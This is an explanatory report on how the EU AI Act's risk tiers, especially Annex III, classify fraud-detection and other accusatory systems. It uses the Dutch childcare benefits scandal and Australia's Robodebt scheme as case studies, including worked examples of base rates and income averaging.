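# How risk tier schemes classify AI systems that look for wrongdoing in the people they assess

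## Risk tiers and systems that look for wrongdoing in the people they assess

A risk tier scheme is a law or policy that sorts AI systems into levels of risk and attaches heavier duties to the higher levels. The best-known one is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with four levels. The Act bans the practices in the top level. Companies and public bodies may use systems in the second level, called high-risk, if they meet requirements on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The third level carries only duties of openness, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The fourth level covers all other systems and carries no duties under the Act. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, repeats an estimate in its public answers about the law that 85% of systems would fall into this level.

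Most risk tier schemes classify AI systems by deployment context, meaning the sector and task in which they are used, such as lending, hiring, policing or welfare. Because adversarial-facing systems are used in many sectors, these schemes can put them in different tiers. Operators use such systems to find grounds to accuse, penalise, refuse or remove the people assessed, rather than to serve them. Welfare offices use them to pick out claimants who may be cheating, banks and insurers to pick out customers who may be committing fraud, and online platforms to remove posts and close accounts. The typical harm in all these sectors is that an innocent person comes under suspicion. Putting the systems in different tiers could be a mistake, but it could also be sensible, since an innocent person usually loses far more to a mistaken welfare investigation than to a deleted comment.

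### Why legislators sort by use

Legislators could classify AI systems by criteria other than deployment context. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes how the Act itself treats general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, according to their capabilities. A law could also classify systems by technique, or only after measuring how much harm each one does.

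For systems built for a particular job, sorting by use has practical advantages over all of these. A company, its customers and the regulator can all read the list before the company writes any code. Nobody can measure the harm a system has done until it has harmed people. Technique is a poor guide too, since the same statistical method can recommend songs or decide who gets a flat. The duties are also expensive, so legislators wanted them to fall on few systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the high-risk category is meant to be "limited and proportionate".

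On its *AI Act* web page, the European Commission argues that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. Its examples are a hiring decision and an application for a public benefit. Opacity is the same technical problem in every setting, but it matters more when someone's job or income depends on the decision.

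This approach uses the sector as a proxy for harm, but a system's sector does not always match the harm it can do. EU legislators acknowledge in a recital (an explanatory paragraph) to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, that bias can also arise in AI systems outside the high-risk category. Their example is a risk-scoring tool for public permits or licences, which can restrict people's rights or shut some groups out of public services. The legislators did not add such tools to the high-risk list. Instead, they allowed providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The same article specifies that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

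### The order of questions in the EU AI Act

Suppose a city buys a program that scores benefit recipients by how likely they are to be cheating. To learn what the AI Act requires, the city's lawyers must answer a series of questions in order, and an early answer can end the inquiry.

Under the EU AI Act, classification starts with whether a program is an AI system at all. The legal definition requires that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A model that learned from past fraud cases meets this definition. A program that only carries out rules officials wrote by hand may not, however much damage it does. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that not every automated decision-making system falls under the Act.

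The list of banned practices comes next and now has nine entries, two of which resemble the city's program. One is social scoring. The other is predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, which the Act bans when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about an individual. Both bans apply only under certain conditions, so a fraud score is not banned just because it resembles one of these practices.

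If no ban applies, lawyers ask whether the use is high-risk. According to the European Commission's page on the draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, and has little to do with fraud or moderation. The second is Annex III, a closed list of stand-alone uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. To qualify under Annex III, a system must match one of the specific uses listed under an area, not just work in that area.

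Small differences in how those uses are worded can therefore determine whether a system is listed. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, under essential services, point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. So a bank's loan score is on the list, but point 5(b) doesn't cover the program that the same bank uses to check the same customer for fraud.

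The drafters of Annex III included several systems that look for wrongdoing, or the risk of it, in the people they assess. They include systems that detect cheating in exams, lie detectors for police and border officials, and systems that assess a person's risk of offending or the security risk of someone entering the EU. But the list has no general entry for such systems. Each is listed under its own sector, so a use in an unlisted sector, such as removing ordinary users' posts from online platforms, is left off.

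Under the Act, whether a system matches an entry depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. A vendor could try to evade this rule by selling a fraud score as a general data tool, and the European Commission tries to prevent that in the draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples and marketing promote it. A buyer can also take on the provider's duties, as the city would if it bought a program meant for checking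 suppliers' invoices and used it on benefit claimants, so long as the new use was high-risk.

The provider makes the first judgment on all this, and national market surveillance authorities supervise it. Nobody approves the classification beforehand.

The filter, Article 6(3) of the Act, lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if its task is narrow or preparatory and it does not materially influence the decision. A provider that relies on the filter must write down its reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database. Systems that profile people cannot use the filter. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, thinks that this excludes a wide range of commercial systems, since those used in recruitment, credit, migration and law enforcement usually do some profiling. The city's program is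 also excluded, because a score for how likely a named person is to be cheating is a prediction about that person from personal data, which is profiling. Whether a system that scores individuals is high-risk therefore depends almost entirely on whether it matches an entry on the list.

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, give the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) adequate instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need an outside body for this, so the provider of a welfare fraud score does its own assessment.

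### The same records, used for and against the person

A welfare office typically records who lives in each household on its books, how old they are, what they earn and what rent they pay. An analyst could search those records for people who qualify for a benefit but have never claimed it, such as a pensioner whose income has fallen below the threshold. The analyst could also look for people receiving a benefit they should not have, such as a claimant whose tax file shows undeclared wages. Both searches might use identical data and the same learning method, but the first results in a letter inviting someone to apply, while the second sends a case to an investigator and may lead to a demand for repayment.

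Both programs can pick out someone wrongly, which is a false positive, or miss someone they should have picked out, which is a false negative. When the office is looking for missing benefits, a false positive wastes postage and a few minutes of somebody's time, but a false negative leaves a person without money they needed. When the office is looking for cheats, a false negative costs the treasury money, and the person the program missed is, if anything, better off. A false positive harms an honest claimant, who has to prove their honesty, possibly while the office withholds their income.

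Researchers on fairness in machine learning describe this difference as one between punitive and assistive interventions. Pedro Saleiro, Rayid Ghani and colleagues at the University of Chicago built it into *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing models that they released in 2018. The toolkit includes a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure, and one question on it is whether the intervention that follows the prediction is punitive or assistive. For a punitive intervention, the auditor should compare how often the model wrongly flags people in each group. For an assistive one, the comparison should be of how often it misses people who needed help. An auditor who skips the question can certify a model as fair using the less important measure.

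The distinction between helping people and accusing them is not always clear. Lenders use credit scores both to grant and to refuse loans, and agencies use eligibility checks both to award and to refuse benefits. An operator can also switch from accusing to helping without changing the model, for instance by sending an adviser to help the households that a fraud score flags. Whether a system helps or accuses therefore depends on how it is used, which is an argument for classifying systems by use, as the AI Act does. But Annex III mostly defines use by sector and task, and its entries seldom separate helping from accusing.

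On its wording alone, point 5(a) makes the welfare program that finds unclaimed benefits easier to classify as high-risk than the one that finds possible cheats, which is slightly odd. The first program evaluates whether people are eligible for benefits, so it seems to be covered. The second is covered too if the office uses its output to cut or reclaim a benefit. If investigators only use the output to decide whom to visit, coverage is less certain, because it depends on whether choosing a person for investigation counts as evaluating eligibility.

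### How rare wrongdoing changes what a flag means

A flag is an output that marks a person or case for further checking without deciding the matter. How much suspicion a flag justifies depends on the quality of the system and on the base rate, which is the share of the assessed people who have done what the system looks for.

If a system assesses 100,000 claimants, of whom 2% cheat, there are 2,000 cheats and 98,000 honest people. Suppose it catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claimants, which would be a respectable performance for a model working from administrative records. It then flags 1,600 cheats and 9,800 honest people. About 14% of the 11,400 flagged people are cheating, and this share is the system's precision.

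The system has not malfunctioned. Honest claimants outnumber cheats by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high success rate on the small one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of cheats that the system catches and *f* the share of honest people whom it wrongly flags, then

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *s* and *f* fixed at 80% and 10%, precision depends only on how common cheating is:

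| Share of claimants who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest people flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 400 | 9,950 | 4% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 9,800 | 14% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% |

At a base rate of 10%, the same system with the same error rates is right about nearly half the people it flags. It flags only slightly fewer honest people, 9,000 instead of 9,800, but five times as many real cheats. To reach a precision of 50% at the 2% base rate, the developers would have to cut the share of honest claimants wrongly flagged from 10% to about 1.6%.

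An official could fairly call 14% a good result. Investigators who picked claimants at random would find a cheat 2% of the time, so the system makes each visit seven times as productive, which is why offices buy these systems. Whether the 9,800 honest households are harmed depends on what happens after the flag. If a trained person looks at the file and closes it, most of them may never know they were flagged. If the office stops payments as soon as the flag appears, all 9,800 lose their income.

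The example also shows why a single accuracy figure is of little use here. The system classifies 89,800 of the 100,000 claimants correctly, so a vendor could advertise accuracy of about 90%. A program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare it, along with the measure they used, but it sets no figure and prescribes no measure. A provider could comply on paper without disclosing that the system wrongly flagged 9,800 people.

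Another difficulty is that the office rarely knows the base rate of fraud. It knows only about the cheats it has caught, and it caught them by investigating people it already suspected. So an estimate of precision before deployment is partly a guess about how much fraud exists.

A list of deployment contexts includes none of these quantities. Two fraud systems with precisions of 4% and 47% could fall under the same entry in Annex III. A defender of the tier approach would accept this because the tier only decides who has to do the careful work, and the provider then examines error rates as part of its risk management and accuracy duties. That seems right for systems on the list, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to do the calculation for systems that aren't on it.

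### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much.

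A provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. The European bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Systems already in use get more time, and some may be exempt indefinitely. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, the Act will apply to it only once somebody significantly changes its design. The exemption covers the type of system, not just the individual copy, so a vendor that sells one copy of a listed system in 2027 can keep selling the same system unchanged afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The city in the example could therefore run its fraud score for more than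 three years from now before any high-risk duty applied to it. Most of the bans, however, have applied to both old and new systems since February 2025.

The main official source on what the Annex III entries mean is still a draft. The European Commission published its guidelines on high-risk classification for comment on 19 May 2026 and later extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls the guidelines the Commission's most detailed material on the subject. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators are likely to start from them. Parts of the draft are already out of date. For example, it gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for systems already in use, but the amending Regulation has since moved that date. Secure Privacy, a company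 that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

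## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2011 the Dutch tax administration pursued childcare benefit fraud so hard that it treated parents who had made small mistakes, and some who had made none, as fraudsters. Many had to repay everything they had received. Families fell into debt, some lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Among other tools, the tax administration used a self-learning model that scored applications by how likely they were to be wrong. The model matches an entry in Annex III quite well, but much of the damage came from the rules and decisions around it.

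### The benefit and the risk model

Parents in the Netherlands pay their childcare provider, and the state refunds part of the cost. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a low-income household could get back up to 96% and a high-income household 33.3%. Toeslagen ("allowances"), a division of the tax administration, awards the money, checks claims and recovers overpayments. It pays in advance and works out the final amount afterwards, so a parent whose income turns out higher than expected can owe money without having done anything wrong.

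The fullest account of the risk classification model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. About 583,000 households received the benefit at the time. The scheme paid first and checked later, which left it open to abuse. A criminal gang exploited this by bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and claiming benefits in their names. Toeslagen had been shifting its attention towards fraud since 2011, partly for political reasons, and the Bulgarian case pushed it further. It began using the model in 2013.

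Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The training produced a scorecard that assigned points to a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The model used the scorecard to give each new application, and each change to an existing one, a risk score between 0 and 1. It was self-learning in the sense that when staff retrained it with more examples, indicators could appear or drop out without anyone rewriting the rules by hand. The regulator obtained eight scorecards from between March 2016 and April 2019, so the model seems to have changed at intervals rather than with every new case.

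Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but it is unclear how many. According to one account given to the regulator, officials received the top 100 from each month, while Toeslagen wrote that they in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. In an April 2022 letter to Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said that about 79,000 people were checked between 2014 and 2019 after the model selected them. That is around 1,100 a month, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 100, even though the government's analysis also covered rent benefit.

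One indicator was whether a person had Dutch citizenship. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and everyone else got a higher risk score regardless of nationality. The tax administration dates this indicator to 2013, and the regulator could document it from March 2016 to October 2018. The director of Toeslagen told the regulator that foreign nationality alone was never enough for a high score. The government's 2022 analysis supports that, since people reached the top risk group only by scoring high on several indicators.

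Nationality has some bearing on the benefit, because foreign parents must be living in the country lawfully. But the yes/no citizenship question was a poor test of that. It put a German parent registered with a Dutch municipality, who is entitled to the benefit, in the same group as someone with no right of residence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggested a better indicator: whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a municipality, or a non-EU citizen with a valid residence permit. Toeslagen never used one like it. It dropped the citizenship question in October 2018 because, it said, retraining had shown that the question no longer helped to predict errors.

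A high score stopped the draft decision from going through automatically and sent it to an official. The official could see what the applicant had entered and could contact them, but could not see which indicators had raised the score. Toeslagen could delay paying the new amount during the review, and usually sent the applicant a letter asking for documents. If the official approved the claim, Toeslagen paid the arrears.

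The director described the model's aim as protective, saying that parents would not face large repayments later if officials caught mistakes early. A model that finds likely errors could have served that aim, with an official phoning the parent to correct the form.

### From a high score to a debt

Amnesty International describes how Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits office, suspended parents' payments and then demanded further proof that they were entitled to them. Parents who asked what was missing, or which information the office thought was false, often got no answer. An official who reviewed a high-scoring application could label the parent a fraudster however minor the error. Toeslagen could reclaim everything it had paid and stop future payments if the childcare contract lacked a signature, or if parents paid their own share of the cost late or incompletely.

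Poorer parents often faced larger debts because they had received more. For example, a low-income family with childcare costs of €15,000 would receive 96% of that, or €14,400, and have to pay the remaining €600 itself. If it paid only €500, the €100 shortfall could lead to a demand for the whole €14,400. A high-income family with the same costs and shortfall would have had about €5,000 to repay, the amount it had received.

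A second rule made the debt harder to pay. If a parent whom officials had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the tax administration recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without verifying it, and this barred the parent from repaying in instalments. According to Amnesty, the administration used the €3,000 threshold to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. In the example, the low-income family would owe €14,400 at once, and the high-income family's €5,000 debt would also be over the threshold.

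Amnesty, citing the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair, reports that the tax administration had to show that it recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection. This rewarded officials for recovering money whether or not the accusation was right.

### What the investigations found

In a 2017 report on 232 families, the National Ombudsman concluded that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh. The data protection regulator began an inquiry that year after a tip that Toeslagen was recording applicants' second nationalities. The tax administration replied in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that its earlier answers had been incorrect or incomplete. *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, an article from the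 Dutch tax publisher Nextens, quotes the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that the tax administration had put investigators on the wrong track several times.

The regulator found three unlawful uses of nationality: keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using citizenship as an indicator in the model, and using nationality in investigations of organised fraud. It found the last two discriminatory as well. In December 2021 it fined the tax administration. Nextens gives the amount as €2.75 million, which is less than the state now pays to any hundred parents it recognises as victims.

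The regulator called the practice discrimination by nationality because it did not find enough evidence that Toeslagen had intended, or could have foreseen, a distinction by race or ethnic origin. Amnesty calls it racial profiling, because scoring foreigners as riskier assumes a link between origin and fraud. The disagreement has legal consequences because EU data protection law gives special protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, and the regulator decided that nationality did not qualify for that protection here.

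Dropping the citizenship question would not have removed the bias. The government's analysis, sent to the Tweede Kamer in 2022, found that the people selected most often were single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. A report sent to the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house, traces part of this to a different indicator, "age-BSN". The BSN is the Dutch citizen service number, and the indicator presumably compared someone's age with when they got the number, which would pick out people who had immigrated as adults.

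In December 2020 the parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government fell a month later. Estimates of how many families the scandal affected have never been firm. By June 2021, according to Amnesty, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000. About 70,000 children had also been compensated.

### Compensation in 2026

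The finance ministry has had trouble telling victims from other parents when awarding compensation. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which relied on internal emails and memos and on seven people closely involved in the assessments. They said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. The ministry is not reclaiming the money, which totals at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for parents who had been wronged. Any count of recognised victims therefore overstates the harm, though nobody knows exactly by how much.

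The first round of assessments is nearly over. According to the government's progress report for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), the main remaining task is compensating parents for damage that the standard payment doesn't cover. Parents can claim this compensation from the government or through SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien.

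The foundation is the bottleneck. It handles about 300 claims a month but needs to handle at least 675 if every eligible parent is to get an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). That implies roughly 10,000 outstanding claims, which would take until about mid-2029 at the current pace. The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, has set up a taskforce to speed up the work. Parents wait 180 days before the foundation starts on a claim, according to a figure an MP put to the government in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026).

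Some harms are still in dispute. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government was not going ahead for now with a promised review of all cases in which authorities had taken victims' children into care. In November a court in The Hague published a ruling holding the state liable for damage to an affected parent's children. Three MPs have since asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

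### Where the model would fall today

If Toeslagen introduced the same model now, the model would almost certainly be an AI system, because it learned its scorecard from past cases. The bans probably would not apply. The model predicted incorrect applications, not crimes, and the European Commission's draft guidelines treat a fraud score for benefit applicants as high-risk as long as it is not banned social scoring.

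Point 5(a) of Annex III, on public authorities' decisions about essential benefits, could cover it. Toeslagen is a public authority, and the draft guidelines list family benefits and childcare among the benefits and services that can count as essential. The guidelines classify benefits by type rather than by recipient, so childcare benefit can count as essential even though it also goes to well-off parents who hardly need it.

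The remaining question is whether choosing applications for a manual check counts as evaluating eligibility. The Commission's draft addresses this with an example close to the Dutch procedure, in which a system flags benefit applications that show irregularities or signs of fraud and a case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission calls this system high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. A score that only chooses which existing recipients to investigate is harder to classify, but the Dutch model held up draft decisions on money that people had applied for.

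An official reviewed each case the model selected, but that would not change the model's tier under the AI Act. Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot escape the high-risk tier simply by adding a human check. The review did matter under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it led Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens not to apply the rule against solely automated decisions to the model.

Toeslagen also could not have used the AI Act's exemption from the high-risk tier, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. The Dutch data protection regulator found that the model profiled applicants as the GDPR defines profiling, and the AI Act uses the same definition.

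Point 6 of Annex III covers several uses of AI in law enforcement, but recital 59 excludes systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings. The European Commission goes by a body's task rather than its name, so a tax office counts as a law enforcement authority only when it is preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crimes. Toeslagen had no criminal investigation powers, though it could pass suspected fraud to the FIOD, a separate service that did. The model would therefore fall outside point 6. However, the exclusion applies only to point 6, and a benefit run by a tax office still counts as a benefit under point 5(a).

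Under the draft guidelines, the model is therefore high-risk. The extra time for public-sector systems already in use may matter for its successor, the *behandelkeuzemodel* ("treatment choice model"). Before the successor's definitive introduction, Palmen-Schlangen (2025), the same state secretary, wrote to parliament that its criteria prevent the unfair selection of particular groups. If the successor counts as AI and nobody redesigns it, the Act's high-risk rules will not require anyone to show that the criteria do this until 2030.

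### If the same support were a tax credit

The Netherlands could give parents the same money through the income tax. If the family with €14,400 of support owed €3,000 in tax, a credit that could only reduce tax would cancel the €3,000, but the family would lose the other €11,400. To match the present benefit, the tax office would have to pay that amount in cash.

The draft guidelines exclude tax remission from point 5(a) because it is not a benefit or service as such, even if it helps people financially. This exclusion clearly covers the €3,000, but it is much less clear whether it covers the €11,400. Parents would receive that amount as money and depend on it in the same way, which is a good argument for calling it a family benefit, but the guidelines don't discuss credits that exceed the tax owed. Toeslagen would be the first to judge whether the exclusion applies, and it would have an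 interest in reading it broadly.

If the exclusion covered the whole credit, point 6 would not make a model that flags doubtful claims high-risk either. The European Commission gives the example of a customs system that estimates whether goods break import rules and flags them for officers. That system is not high-risk because it supports compliance checks rather than criminal investigation, and the tax credit model looks much the same. The model would have no high-risk duties, even though it would give the same parents the same scores from the same data, and their payments would be delayed just as long.

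If the FIOD used the scores to find criminal suspects, that use would still fall under point 6. The system might also fall under point 6 if a court decided that a penalty that Dutch law calls administrative is in substance criminal. Under EU law, that depends on the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the national label. Barring a parent from paying in instalments is probably not severe enough by itself. Data protection law would apply either way, and the regulator based its findings and fine on it.

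There is a reasonable case for the exclusion in general. Tax offices select returns for audit all the time, and most of those checks, such as those on a company's deductions, do not affect whether anyone can pay their rent. Classifying every such system as high-risk would be expensive and would protect few people. The exclusion causes problems when a tax measure serves as a benefit, and a sentence in the final guidelines on credits paid out in cash would fix most of them.

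### What the high-risk duties would have changed

The duties would have helped most with the citizenship indicator. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and take steps against it. Toeslagen could easily have compared selection rates for Dutch and foreign applicants, because it held the nationality data. A proper comparison would also have exposed the age-BSN indicator, which removing the citizenship question did not affect.

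Officials would have known more too, because the duties on instructions and human oversight are meant to let them interpret the output. An official who cannot see why an application scored 0.9 cannot judge whether the reason was a good one. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. It is less certain that this right would have helped the family in the example, because Toeslagen could have answered that it had based the decision on the unpaid €100 and not on the score.

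A public body must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Amnesty found that the tax administration made no such assessment before it adopted the model. The government released a data protection assessment in 2021, but that document, Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling*, refers to the GDPR taking effect in May 2018, five years after the model came into use.

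How much these duties achieve depends on the provider's honesty. Toeslagen would have been both provider and deployer, and would have assessed its own compliance. The same office gave the data protection regulator wrong answers for almost two years. Outside supervision would still exist, but something would have to prompt an investigation, as the tip to the regulator did in 2017.

The accuracy duty would not have addressed the more basic cause of harm, which was treating incorrect forms as fraud. The model predicted which applications were incorrect, and an unsigned form is incorrect, so flagging that family would have been right and would have raised the model's precision. Even a perfectly accurate and unbiased model would have sent families into the same recovery process, and probably more of them, since it would have found more mistakes.

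No requirement on the model would have changed the recovery of whole sums, the €3,000 threshold or the pressure to cover costs. Officials chose these policies, or applied the law in this way, and could have done the same to parents picked at random. A good impact assessment might have covered what happened to people after the model flagged them, and a determined assessor might have objected. But the AI Act does not require a benefits office to reply to letters or to recover only what a parent owes. Parents spent years in procedures in which nobody told them what they had done wrong. In 2016 and 2017, four advisory councils warned that the benefits system could push people into serious debt, but the government took years to act.

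The Act would also not have covered some of the selection. The government told the Tweede Kamer in 2021 that the software that awarded and refused the benefit applied rules based on the legislation, so it may not be AI in law. A separate team called CAF looked for childcare agencies and others who organised fraud. It sometimes looked up the model's risk scores, but the tax administration told the regulator that CAF did not use the model to choose its cases. There seems to be no figure for how many victims were selected in each way. Amnesty, whose report is about the model, doesn't claim that the model caused all the harm.

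One of the worst examples of discrimination involved no model. In January 2014, after a tip about false deductions in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, Toeslagen pulled the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for an allowance since the start of 2013. The list included 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The office's own review found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called this use of nationality extremely improper, a stronger criticism than it made of the model. Someone had filled in a request form and received the list as a spreadsheet. The AI Act would not apply to a database search like that because it does not involve inference.

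## Robodebt in Australia: a harmful system that was not AI

A government can also accuse people on a large scale with a program that involves no inference. From July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government compared welfare records with tax records by computer and demanded money from people whose figures did not match. The Federal Court judge who approved the latest compensation wrote that the government had unlawfully demanded at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

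### How averaging produced a debt

People on Australian income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight fell as earnings rose. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher, the department treated the difference as a sign of a possible overpayment.

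Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, with no earnings. They report everything truthfully. Suppose also that claimants can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 60 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above that. These rates are illustrative, since the real ones varied between benefits and years.

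The tax record shows 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. On those figures, the benefit should have been 0.60 × ($1,000 − $150) = $510 lower each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt comes to $6,630, although the person owes nothing.

Averaging also understates the person's income in the fortnights they worked, but this doesn't cancel out the overstatement in the other fortnights, because they drew no benefit while working. Someone who worked for only four fortnights at the same wage and claimed for the other 22 would still face a false debt of about $2,080.

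A dishonest claimant could have an identical tax record. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed benefit for half the year and hid the earnings would also have an annual total of $26,000, and would really owe $6,630. Telling these two people apart requires knowing when each earned the money, which the annual total does not show.

Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on income averaging for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the Australian tax and academic years do not coincide. People who need income support for only part of a year are also likely to have uneven earnings, so the assumption was least reliable for the people the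 department applied it to.

### Who had to prove what

Centrelink, the government's benefits office, wrote to people about the difference between the two sets of figures and asked them to confirm or update their income. If they sent in their earnings, staff could use those. If they didn't explain the difference, the department decided they owed a specific amount.

The person in the example would have had to show that they earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights, perhaps several years earlier, and their former employer might have closed since then. Before the scheme, the department usually checked such mismatches by hand and could ask employers for payroll records. Robodebt passed most of that work to the recipient.

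A mismatch was a reasonable flag, and some of the people it picked out had been overpaid. The 2026 settlement has a category for people whose properly recalculated debts were at least as large as the sums the government had recovered from them. But the department treated a mismatch as a debt whenever the recipient failed to rebut it. According to Beach, it then took the money from future benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts, and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 people.

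Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* quotes the inquiry's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Some people took their own lives after receiving a debt demand. The 2026 settlement covers relatives and others close to a person who died, if the debt materially contributed to the death and they suffered a psychiatric illness as a result.

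### Warnings, court cases and inquiries

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required officials to assess people on their actual income for each fortnight and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. By March the proposal for Cabinet stated that the plan needed no legislation and would not change how officials assessed income, and it did not mention averaging. The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

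Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaged income as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it in other people's cases. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized, and lawyers filed a class action that month. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) says that the government reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero in 2020, and that the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. The Federal Court approved a settlement of about $112 million in June 2021.

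A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, began work in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It heard 115 witnesses and found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It also found that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty were apparent by the beginning of 2017, nearly three years before the scheme ended. It criticised Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015, for failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed and so allowing Cabinet to be misled.

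The inquiry released thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had committed misfeasance in public office by knowingly or recklessly acting unlawfully. Beach approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $475 million in compensation on top of the earlier $112 million, and about 125,000 people had registered for it, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

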